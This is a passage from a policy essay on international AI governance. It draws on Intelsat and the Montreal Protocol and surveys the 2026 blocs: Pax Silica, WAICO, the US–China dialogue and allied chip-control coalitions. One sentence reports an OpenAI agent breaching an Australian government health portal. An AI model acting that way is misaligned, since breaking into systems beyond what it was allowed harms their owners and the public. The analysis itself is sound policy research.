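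Congress created a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to represent the United States. The US government kept negotiations over a global satellite system away from the United Nations, where it expected Soviet delay and demands for one vote per country. Nineteen states, including Vatican City, negotiated the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, which opened for signature in 1964.

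Each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on estimated telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The annex to the agreement gave the United States 61.0 percent (Hadshar's figure of 60.1 appears to be a slip), Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each.

- Later members could take no more than 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 percent.
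- When members could not agree unanimously, a simple majority of votes settled routine matters, so the United States could outvote everyone else.
- Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed 12.5 points of support on top of the American votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European votes.
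- If members had still not decided after 60 days, the extra support required for some of these matters fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could delay the system for two months, but they could not stop it if the three other allies sided with Washington.

Comsat managed the system. Members received profits in proportion to their shares and could freely use inventions made under Intelsat's contracts. The agreement excluded launch rockets from this sharing without giving a reason, but rockets that can launch satellites can also carry warheads.

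In exchange for these lopsided terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. A committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States government then had to call a conference within three months. The members aimed to have a new agreement in force by January 1970, but the interim terms would continue until a replacement took effect, so delay favoured the United States. Talks opened on time in February 1969, and the permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target.

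The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) reduced American control of Intelsat. Abbott Washburn, who helped negotiate the agreement for the United States, told Comsat History, an oral history project, that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". The agreement gave each member state one vote in an assembly. Votes on the Board of Governors still depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40 percent. Major decisions needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent, the United States could block a measure under the first rule but not, by itself, under the second, so it had lost both its majority and its certain veto. Comsat handed over management of Intelsat by 1979.

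The American share kept falling as membership and traffic grew. By 1996 Intelsat had 139 member countries and Comsat held 19 percent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By then many of Intelsat's owners were national telephone companies that also controlled access to their home markets, so they had a reason to keep competitors out. Developing countries resisted reform because they feared losing affordable service. Members privatised the organisation in 2001.

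The interim arrangement produced results quickly. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, eight years after Kennedy's first public commitment. The arrangement also gave the allies a peaceful way to reduce American control. But the members were friends dividing control of a profitable service, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink anyway. The Soviet Union stayed outside and set up a small rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat could tolerate this because a Soviet satellite network did not threaten anyone's survival.

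### An Intelsat for AGI

Hadshar suggests using early Intelsat as a model if states decide to build AGI together, which she defines as AI that matches the best people at practically every kind of mental work with economic value. A few allies would first negotiate interim terms, with weighted votes that leave the United States in control and larger majorities for important decisions. Founding members might have full access to the technology and later members less. The project could also influence what kind of AI its members build. Intelsat chose satellites that stay above one point on Earth over the lower-orbit satellites AT&T had favoured, which suited poorer countries because the ground stations were cheaper.

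Forethought's more concrete proposal borrows heavily from Intelsat and includes draft treaty text, although its author is not confident about every part. A small group of democracies would run the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, close to the minimum share it secured in Intelsat in 1964. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI. Members would ban the most advanced training runs elsewhere and divide control of the computing hardware and the trained models among themselves. The author expects most of the benefit to come from the monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A monopoly would also allow the project to slow down if the systems proved hard to control.

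Hadshar is careful about how far the comparison goes. She does not argue that an international AGI project is desirable, nor that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the wartime Manhattan Project. She lists several differences between satellites and AGI:

- AGI would have much greater military value, so the United States might refuse to share it even with allies.
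- Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments had paid for much of the early work on satellites.
- The United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for chips and chipmaking machines, which gives allies more bargaining power than they had in 1964 but might make the talks slower.

She also leaves open how to enforce commitments if one member gains a decisive advantage. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggested that a project with many member states might be unable to stop the technology from leaking. Leaks could defeat the purpose of a monopoly. Hadshar considers limiting membership to countries that already share intelligence, which would reduce the risk of leaks but make the project look even more like a closed alliance.

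The timing of the renegotiation is the weakest part of the analogy. America's partners accepted poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be stronger by 1969. Hadshar acknowledges that the American lead in AI might instead grow. If the project built superintelligence during the interim period, the most important decisions would already have been made when the conference met, and the other members might have little bargaining power left. An interim agreement for AI would need to postpone the most dangerous development until the permanent terms were in force, or at least give the smaller members a veto over it.

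A monopoly on AGI would also be harder to keep than Intelsat's. Intelsat's interim terms disallowed separate regional systems, but its permanent agreement gave members a procedure for setting them up. Neither agreement could bind the Soviet Union. Members of an AGI monopoly could not ignore China the way Intelsat's members could ignore Intersputnik, the Soviet-led rival. Including China would probably make the negotiation slower and harder, as Hadshar recognises, but shutting it out could provoke a preventive attack.

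### The Montreal Protocol: staggered timetables

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, so no country had to go first alone. The United States and the Soviet Union both ratified in 1988, and the limits began to apply the following year. A special clause let countries count certain factories already under construction, which suited the Soviet five-year plan.

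For CFCs, the 1987 text set these limits on annual consumption:

| Limit | Industrial countries | Developing countries with low consumption |
|---|---|---|
| **100 percent of baseline** | From July 1989 | From July 1999 |
| **80 percent of baseline** | From July 1993 | From July 2003 |
| **50 percent of baseline** | From July 1998 | From July 2008 |
| **Baseline** | Consumption in 1986 | Average for 1995–97, or 0.3 kg a person if lower |

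For example, an industrial country that consumed 100,000 tonnes in 1986, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to ozone, had to keep to 100,000 tonnes at first, then 80,000 and finally 50,000. A developing country of 50 million people that used 5,000 tonnes, or 0.1 kilograms a person, could let its consumption grow to 15,000 tonnes during the grace period. If it averaged 10,000 tonnes in 1995–97, that average became its baseline, and its limit was 10,000 tonnes from 1999, 8,000 from 2003 and 5,000 from 2008, the same amount it had used originally.

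The grace period therefore gave poorer countries room to develop before they had to cut their use of CFCs. It also rewarded them for using more CFCs in the baseline years. A similar rule for AI would encourage states to buy as many chips as possible before a freeze. A country that cut CFCs late did limited extra harm, but one with ten extra years to develop advanced AI might overtake those that had stopped.

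The Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, an exporting member could no longer subtract sales to non-members when calculating its own consumption, so those sales counted against its domestic allowance. Developing members could not export the chemicals to non-members from that date. Members also planned to ban imports of products containing the chemicals and to consider a ban on goods made with them.

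A country could avoid the import bans without joining the treaty if it showed that it met the same limits and reported its data. Countries also gained little by waiting to join, because late joiners had to accept all the duties then in force, subject to any grace period they were entitled to. Access to a large market could give AI firms a similar incentive to comply.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In the original text, members promised only to help poorer countries obtain substitutes and aid, without saying who would pay. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries would cover poorer countries' extra costs of complying. They planned to spend $160 million over the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations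 had ratified the Protocol.

Members also tightened the timetable. Expert panels had to review the science at least every four years. Two-thirds of the members voting could then make deeper cuts binding on all members without new ratification, provided that majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. Industrial countries ended nearly all their CFC use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Adding new chemicals usually required an amendment, which each state could accept or reject. A 2016 amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming substitutes for CFCs.

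The conditions were unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could expect to sell the replacements. The United States stood to prevent enough skin cancer at home to justify cuts whatever other countries did. No country's military depended on having more CFCs than its rivals. But substitutes still needed development. DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for them in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as controls became more probable. The treaty's timetable then guaranteed a market for substitutes, so its design helped to create one of the favourable conditions that made it work.

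The separate effects of the trade limits and the fund are harder to judge, because most of the remaining countries faced both at once. China and India joined soon after the offer of money, which suggests that the threat of trade limits had not been enough for them. An AI regime could combine the two by restricting chip sales to outsiders and offering members computing power, but it could not easily offer a substitute for the military advantage a government hopes to gain from superintelligence.

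Measurement would be harder too. A tonne of a particular CFC does the same damage every year, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. A fixed limit in FLOP would therefore allow more capability over time, and members would have to keep lowering it to hold capability steady.

The six questions bring out how differently these regimes were built.

| | Coal and Steel Community | Intelsat | Montreal Protocol |
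|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | France, West Germany and four neighbours | The United States and its allies | Large consumers on both sides of the Cold War |
| **What does it rest on?** | Common law and a court | Shared ownership and American technology | Trade limits, later joined by aid |
| **What is phased?** | Market opening and some central powers | Control of the organisation | Cuts, with later dates for poorer countries |
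| **What triggers the next stage?** | Dates and the High Authority's judgement | A scheduled conference | Dates and scientific reviews |
| **What do outsiders get?** | A chance to join, for European states | Satellite service and a chance to invest | Trade limits, unless they meet the same standards |
| **What happens on defection?** | Court action, and fines for companies | Suspension for members that do not pay | A procedure agreed after the treaty |

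None of the three had to restrain core members competing for a decisive military advantage, so they are better evidence for how to enlarge a regime or change its terms than for how to bring rivals into one.

### Frameworks first, protocols later

The Montreal Protocol grew out of the Vienna Convention of 1985, a framework convention. A framework convention sets general aims and creates a forum, but leaves most specific duties to later agreements called protocols, which each state can ratify or decline. This lets states begin to cooperate before they agree on limits. The Montreal Protocol, the first under the Vienna Convention, followed within 30 months.

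Climate negotiators followed the same sequence with much less success. States adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the protocol took effect only in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later withdrew. Kyoto set no binding cuts for developing countries and did not restrict trade with non-members. Fossil fuels were also far more important to the world economy than CFCs, and often had no cheap substitutes. In both cases, the framework convention gave states a place to negotiate but no incentive to accept costly limits.

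*Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), a Völkerrechtsblog post by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, recommends this route for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that China proposed in July 2025. Huang wants binding duties but worries that negotiating them all at once would take years and end in deadlock. A framework convention would let members add duties as they agreed on them. Separate protocols could create a consortium for sharing compute and a facility for testing the most advanced models, each with its own voting rules. Richer members would finance a fund to transfer technology to poorer ones.

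The fund and shared compute would give poorer states a reason to join from the start, which the original Montreal text largely failed to do. But Huang would confine the organisation to civilian AI and leave military uses to other treaties. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence. Excluding military uses makes agreement easier but leaves the most dangerous form of competition outside both designs. Since a bank and an army can use the same model, negotiators of a protocol on civilian models would soon have to address the military uses that the framework had put off.

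A framework also saves time only if states can agree on protocols quickly once they see the need. The Montreal Protocol lets its parties tighten existing limits by vote, which may be its most useful feature for AI, since a ceiling on compute could become obsolete while parliaments were still ratifying it. The United States and China would probably accept such a vote only if each could veto changes to the ceiling.

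## The AI blocs that exist in 2026

The United States and China have each gathered their own group of states, but they have not agreed on any ceiling for AI. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. The two governments also hold occasional talks about AI, and the United Nations has opened a forum for every state. Any layered regime would have to build on these arrangements.

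### The rule that ranked countries

The US government's first attempt at an AI bloc was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The framework ranked countries and set how many advanced chips each could buy, but it had no members.

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy chips almost freely.
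- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each had a limit for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many companies then used to train large models.
- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could expect a refusal.

Middle-tier countries could get chips beyond their limit in several ways. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards it. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its allowance. A company that passed a security review could build up to about 320,000 chips' worth of capacity in one middle-tier country by the end of 2027. Cloud companies based in the top tier could get a general approval if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI capacity in top-tier countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier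 country. American companies also had to keep at least half of it in the United States. An American company with a million chips could therefore put at most 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as the UAE.

The rule restricted where companies could build, but not AI development itself. An American company could train a model of any size in Texas, for example, but not in Abu Dhabi. Washington had not negotiated the tiers with the countries it placed in them. The middle tier included 17 of the European Union's 27 members, which divided the EU's single market.

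The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department objected that the rule would burden American firms and harm relations with the dozens of countries it placed in a second tier. Older controls on sales to China remained.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica replaced the earlier ranking of countries with membership by invitation. Its members sign a non-binding declaration on securing the supply of chips, critical minerals and AI infrastructure, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Ten more members joined at a summit in June 2026, including Germany, the Netherlands, the EU itself, Argentina and Kazakhstan, bringing the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The summit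 also produced a looser Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, in which the United States and 34 other countries favoured a "pro-growth approach" to AI.

The most important change since then came on 15 November, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the American announcement, which lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. Half of them had been in the middle tier of the Diffusion rule. The declaration sets out a common understanding of which technologies need protection. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), these include any whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. The signatories also resolved to set up working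 groups, and the five proposed so far would cover pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in important industries, supply chains, "safe harbors" and security hubs, and the security of AI itself.

Pax Silica cannot enforce any of this. The declaration refers to cooperation in enforcing the members' "respective policies", so each government still relies on its own export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also relies on national licences, but its members have adopted common guidelines for them, and the new working groups might produce similar ones. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has signed the San Francisco text, and an export rule without them would have large gaps.

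The United States can reward members. Tanner and colleagues describe a Pax Fund that is expected to award three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. The money would pay for a platform to record where chips and minerals come from and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama. Access to American technology is worth far more, but its terms can change quickly. The UAE expects a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which the two governments announced in 2025. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November, five days after the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he meant it literally, members would lose one of the main benefits of membership.

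### WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its tentative headquarters are also there. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and it appeals mainly to poorer countries.

WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica because its signatories have agreed to found an organisation, but it is much less clear what the organisation will require of them. The action plan that China's planning ministry released at the conference covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and "security governance", but it does not bind other countries. The binding protocols that Huang recommends for WAICO remain a proposal. It is also unclear how many of the 29 governments have ratified the agreement, or whether others have signed since July.

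The two groups and the rule that preceded them compare as follows.

| | Diffusion rule | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is in the core?** | The United States and 18 allies | The United States and suppliers of chips, minerals and capital | China and mostly poorer countries |
| **What does it rest on?** | American export licences | Declarations, and each member's own controls | A founding agreement and offers of cooperation |
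| **What is phased?** | Allowances for approved companies | Membership and topics | The organisation itself |
| **What triggers the next stage?** | Dates and security reviews | Summits | Unclear |
| **What do outsiders get?** | A limit on chips, or a refusal | Affiliate status for some | A chance to join, for countries that accept China's lead |
| **What happens on defection?** | Loss of licences | No formal penalty | No known penalty |

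### Whether a state can belong to both

According to an account in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, the United States has "reportedly" told signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity that they cannot belong to both groups, adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". Singapore was assured in May that joining Pax Silica did not mean choosing between the United States and China. The same account says it was told by letter in August to choose.

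This is weak evidence for a formal policy, because the text is an AI-generated summary of an opinion article and doesn't identify who saw the letter. The claim is still plausible because it is specific about Singapore. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration three months later, which is consistent with it giving in to pressure or never having meant to leave.

A ban on dual membership would be hard to enforce on AI models. Governments can count and stop shipments of chips, but anyone can download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Caixin Global argues that a ban on Chinese models would damage Singapore's economy without keeping the models out.

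### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The only direct link between the leaders of the two groups is a dialogue that the White House announced in late September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The US calls it the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term.

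The American statement covered talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for calming serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, notes that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose.

Chinese officials gave the agreement less emphasis and continued to use the term "artificial intelligence". On 24 September the commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations (Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026)). Four days later a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether China was giving up its broad approach to AI governance for the narrower American one. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations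 should remain the main channel, but that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). China did call the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

The White House promised that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026), but it is unclear whether it did. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that on 8 October the Chinese foreign ministry would not give a date and referred the question to the department in charge. On 10 November the American lead, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation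 and competition*, 2026). Taiwan's UDN then reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed a round for the 27th, which does not establish that it took place.

The two presidents discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond their countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say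 what they would cover or when negotiations would start.

### The United Nations and trade agreements

The universal layer now consists of a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel, which assesses the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international forum on AI in which all 193 UN members sat together, alongside companies, researchers and civil society groups.

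Neither body can make rules. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that advice would politicise the evidence. That may help Washington and Beijing accept the panel's findings. In its first report, the panel says that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act, but it leaves governments to solve that problem. It also says that the length of software task AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027 and has no mandate to meet after that.

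In the 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In a layered design, a universal body that offered only warnings would therefore disappoint many of the governments it needs. WAICO promises the kind of cooperation these governments asked for, so the UN has good reason to take it seriously as a competitor. The White House adviser whom the United States sent to Geneva stressed adoption and economic growth.

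Trade agreements form a less prominent regional layer. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) announced in October 2025 that it had largely finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which it planned to sign in 2026. The agreement mainly covers matters such as electronic payments and data flows, and its outline treats AI as a topic for cooperation. ASEAN's separate guide to AI governance and ethics is voluntary. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, similarly asks its members to "endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. South Korea has since joined, and China applied in 2021. Because three of the partnership's members also belong to Pax Silica, it is at least a place where the two camps could agree on modest rules.

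Some trade rules could obstruct an AI regime. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada stops governments from demanding a program's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of sale, though it allows regulators to ask for the code in a specific investigation or inspection. Whether a trained model's weights count as source code is uncertain, so negotiators of an inspection scheme would probably want an explicit exception.

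### Restraint or supply

None of these arrangements restrains AI development. Pax Silica's working groups are supposed to encourage innovation and adoption, WAICO promotes cooperation and access, and the UN bodies produce evidence and discussion. American export controls slow Chinese developers, but the United States set them by itself, and they don't slow American developers. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would use chip controls to allow its own developers to slow down, but Pax Silica has no such aim.

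The American government has openly opposed slowing AI development. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government see the most capable models up to 30 days before release, but only if developers agree, and it disclaims any power to license the models. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing, although a separate government centre has testing agreements with five leading companies. A security memorandum issued three days later ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The United States therefore still has no federal law requiring companies to register and test large models, which would be the national layer of a simple layered regime.

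Trump's promise of joint guardrails might be the start of a change, but he made it in remarks that also urged communities to accept more data centres. Some American politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. In Europe, the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, though its transparency rules took effect in August.

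### Harder division or a basis for a deal

The two groups could make the rivalry worse. Caixin Global expects hardware to split between them while models still cross borders. Each side would pay for its own chips, standards and data centres without gaining the security it wanted, because capabilities would still spread through published models. Washington would be turning a supply arrangement into a test of loyalty, while Beijing would be building a permanent organisation to speak for poorer countries. Some writers want middle powers to form a third bloc, partly out of frustration at having to choose between the two.

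Separate hardware would also make a later agreement harder to verify. Foreign sellers have some record of how many chips China has bought from them, but not of how many it makes for itself. Trump acknowledged in November that China would make its own chips if American companies stopped selling to it, but he still wanted to sell it only older ones.

The argument for starting with the blocs is that rivals rarely begin with a comprehensive treaty. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from a Geneva security institute, finds that governments are converging on the same dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. South Korea and China both use thresholds near 10²⁶ FLOP to identify the most powerful systems, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar one. The article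 is right that common definitions would save negotiators time. But these thresholds determine which models get extra scrutiny, and a government can agree to examine a model without agreeing to delay it. Some of the article's evidence also comes from companies and laboratories rather than governments.

The incident channel is the most practical test of this hope. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and each would need technical staff to handle the messages. Chinese frameworks and laws in California and New York already call for rapid reporting, so the main gap is at the US federal level.

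An obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health portals. After a similar breach in China, a prompt explanation might prevent retaliation, but China would have to believe it, and a government might hesitate to reveal how its systems failed. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

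Pax Silica's customs platform is meant to speed up trade, but it could also help inspectors check a limit on computing power, since they would need records of where advanced chips go. Members might refuse to share such records with China, and the records would not cover chips that China makes itself, but they would still let the United States and its partners show what chips they had.

The more immediate danger is that a trade dispute will end the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes new American chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit and a Chinese threat of countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. China has placed the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations, so if those break down, the incident channel may never open.

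## A coalition of allied democracies built on chip controls

Countries can join Pax Silica without regulating their AI companies. Several writers have instead proposed a coalition that would require regulation in return for advanced chips. The United States and its allies would form the core because they control almost every step in making those chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) estimates that they contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

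### Belfield's four institutions

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield gives the most detailed version of this proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), which describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. He assumes the most capable models will keep needing far more compute than others. He estimates that by 2030 one training run could use tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce. Very few companies could afford such a project, and none could easily hide it. Belfield accepts that his case would weaken if developers could reach the same capability with less compute or spread the work across many sites.

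Domestic regulation comes first. A company planning a training run above roughly 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its government and, eventually, submit a risk assessment before starting. It would have to protect the model from theft, let auditors check how large data centres use their chips, and allow independent tests before release. A government could enforce these rules by denying large numbers of advanced chips to companies that refused to comply. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required companies to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the United States now lacks the foundation for the other three institutions.

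An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would make the national rules compatible. It would write common standards, check that members followed them, and help members use AI for public purposes. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government institutes that already test advanced models. Its staff would begin by comparing companies' published promises with their behaviour. Later they could monitor chips remotely, without seeing what the chips were computing, and eventually inspect the largest data centres. Belfield doesn't expect inspections soon, since the IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its own inspection model.

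Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. The ban would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips, and a state could regain access by complying. He thinks the threat would work because chips go out of date so quickly that nobody can stockpile enough to stay competitive. However, old chips keep running, so a state that lost access could still use a dangerous model it already had.

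Finally, an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train the most advanced models itself. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter, for which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access, though the idea is often called a "CERN for AI". The United States would make most decisions after consulting its partners, who would have less formal power than in an Intelsat-style project with weighted votes but could still withdraw their money, energy or chipmaking equipment. The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow with each generation of chips. It would absorb private projects by getting first claim on the newest chips, and eventually perhaps all of them, without formally banning training elsewhere.

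Belfield compares this partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. He ranks it second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the low feasibility ranking matters most because the plan depends on the United States sharing its lead.

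Each institution supports the others and adds to the cost of staying outside.

| Institution | How it supports the others | What a state outside loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic regulation** | Gives the agency national rules to check | Any chance of certification |
| **International AI Agency** | Decides which states qualify for chips | A say in the standards, and help with using AI |
| **Secure Chips Agreement** | Punishes states that fail the agency's checks | Large imports of the newest AI chips |
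| **Allied partnership** | Concentrates the riskiest training where the agency can watch it | Early access to the most capable models |

The chip agreement and the partnership conflict over access to the newest chips. Brazil, for example, might adopt the agency's rules in order to import them. If the partnership then bought them all, Brazil would have accepted inspection without getting the access it was promised. Belfield would let the partnership pass on its older chips to licensed organisations in participating countries, but he reserves participation for American allies.

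### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes a lighter arrangement. Members would commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits, and keeping dangerous systems away from non-members. They would negotiate common standards through a central organisation, but each government would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation and from other member states would check compliance, and powerful members such as the United States would also use intelligence and diplomacy. States that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

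Benefit-sharing has a larger role here than in Belfield's plan. The countries that gained most from AI would have to help the others, for instance with cash, cheap access to models or computing capacity reserved for running them. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help design these commitments from the beginning, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions. He also warns that a country that received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Remote access would reduce this risk because the supplier could cut it off, but the recipient would then depend on the supplier's goodwill.

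*Chips for Peace* does not include a joint project, and O'Keefe thinks the plan would probably work best if private companies did most of the development. Governments may regulate their own military or intelligence projects less strictly than they regulate companies. Belfield's partnership would make that problem central to the coalition, because the governments enforcing the rules would also have a stake in the models.

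### Amodei's coalition, from 2024 to 2026

Amodei started from the fear that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI to dominate other countries and their own people. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente", or loose alliance, of democracies. It would proceed in this order:

1. The democracies would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
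2. They would use the resulting lead, even if it was temporary, to gain military superiority.
3. They would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported the coalition's strategy to promote democracy.
4. As the coalition grew, its remaining adversaries would become isolated. They could then have the same benefits if they stopped competing with the democracies.

Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Cold War when democracies had the upper hand.

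This plan ends peacefully only if the rival trusts the offer. Like Baruch, Amodei would let the leading side keep its advantage until the other had accepted its terms. A government that gave up competing would have little power to enforce the promise of a share in the benefits. China could also see the lead coming and act before the democracies had secured it.

By June 2026, Amodei had proposed a much fuller set of rules for the coalition. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory independent testing of large models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Governments could block the release of a model that failed. Coalition members would coordinate these rules, share chips freely among themselves, defend each other against hostile AI and reject the use of AI for repression. His list of goals for the coalition did not include scaling quickly. Less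 democratic countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually join.

Amodei still thought the lead mattered, and compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If some repressive governments never joined, he wanted the coalition to "contain and outcompete" them.

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked developers to slow down. He proposed three steps:

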